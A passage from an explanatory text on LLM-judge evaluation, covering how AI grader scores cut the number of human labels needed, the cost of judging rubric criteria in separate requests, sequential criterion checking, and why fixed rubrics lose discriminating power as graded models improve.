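AI scores can still reduce the number of human scores needed to estimate an average score. Suppose the grader scores N answers, people score n of them chosen at random, and the grader's scores explain a share ρ² of the variation in people's scores. Once corrected for the grader's bias, the estimate is about as precise as one from n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)) human scores. With 200 human scores and 2,000 answers, that is 364 if ρ² is .5 but only 244 if ρ² is .2. When ρ² is below .2, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends improving the grader or using the human scores alone.

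### What the checks cost

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch have each grader judge each criterion in a separate request, so the number of requests per answer is the number of graders times the number of criteria. A trial with 600 pairs of answers, eight criteria and one grader would take 9,600 requests. Han and Kim paid $236.69 for 129,770 requests, and at that average price the trial would cost about $18. That is too little to justify leaving out candidate criteria, but cost matters more for a grader that will score millions of answers.

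A sequential rule can then save money. With the eight invented criteria, take-the-best would check an average of 3.5 per pair, starting with dangerous instructions. If the diagnosis criterion differed on 80% of pairs instead of 40%, the average would fall to 2.5. The rule saves the most when the early criteria settle many cases, which is a reason to put a common criterion ahead of a rare one of similar validity. The exception is vetoes, which the grader should always check.

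The saving is smaller when compared with a single request that covers the whole rubric. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison with classifiers, separate requests cost about 1.8 times as much as a single request with the OpenAI and Google models. The ratio is limited because the models reason about and explain every criterion either way, and that output accounts for most of the cost. At a ratio of 1.8, checking 3.5 of eight criteria costs about 79% as much as one request for all eight. On dialogues with ten criteria, the ratio for Google's model was 2.5, which would eliminate the saving. A sequential grader also has to wait for each verdict before sending the next request.

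The choice between judging criteria in separate requests or all together may depend on accuracy. *RubricEval* (2026) found separate requests more reliable for checking whether answers followed instructions. But in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, only four of 27 comparisons showed a clear difference, with two favouring each method. A developer can try both methods on the same labelled pairs.

### When the graded models change

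The discrimination rates of a fixed rubric change as models improve. If half of all answers meet a criterion, it differs on about 50% of pairs. Once 95% meet it, it differs on fewer than 10%, and collecting 100 differing pairs takes about 1,050 labelled pairs instead of 200. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes the same problem in training, where rubric scores become less informative as answers approach the highest quality that the criteria can distinguish.

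A list of three criteria that worked for an older model may leave most of a newer model's answers tied. The developer should draw fresh pairs from the new model's answers and add new candidate criteria, because rerunning the selection on the old list can't reveal a fault that none of its criteria cover.
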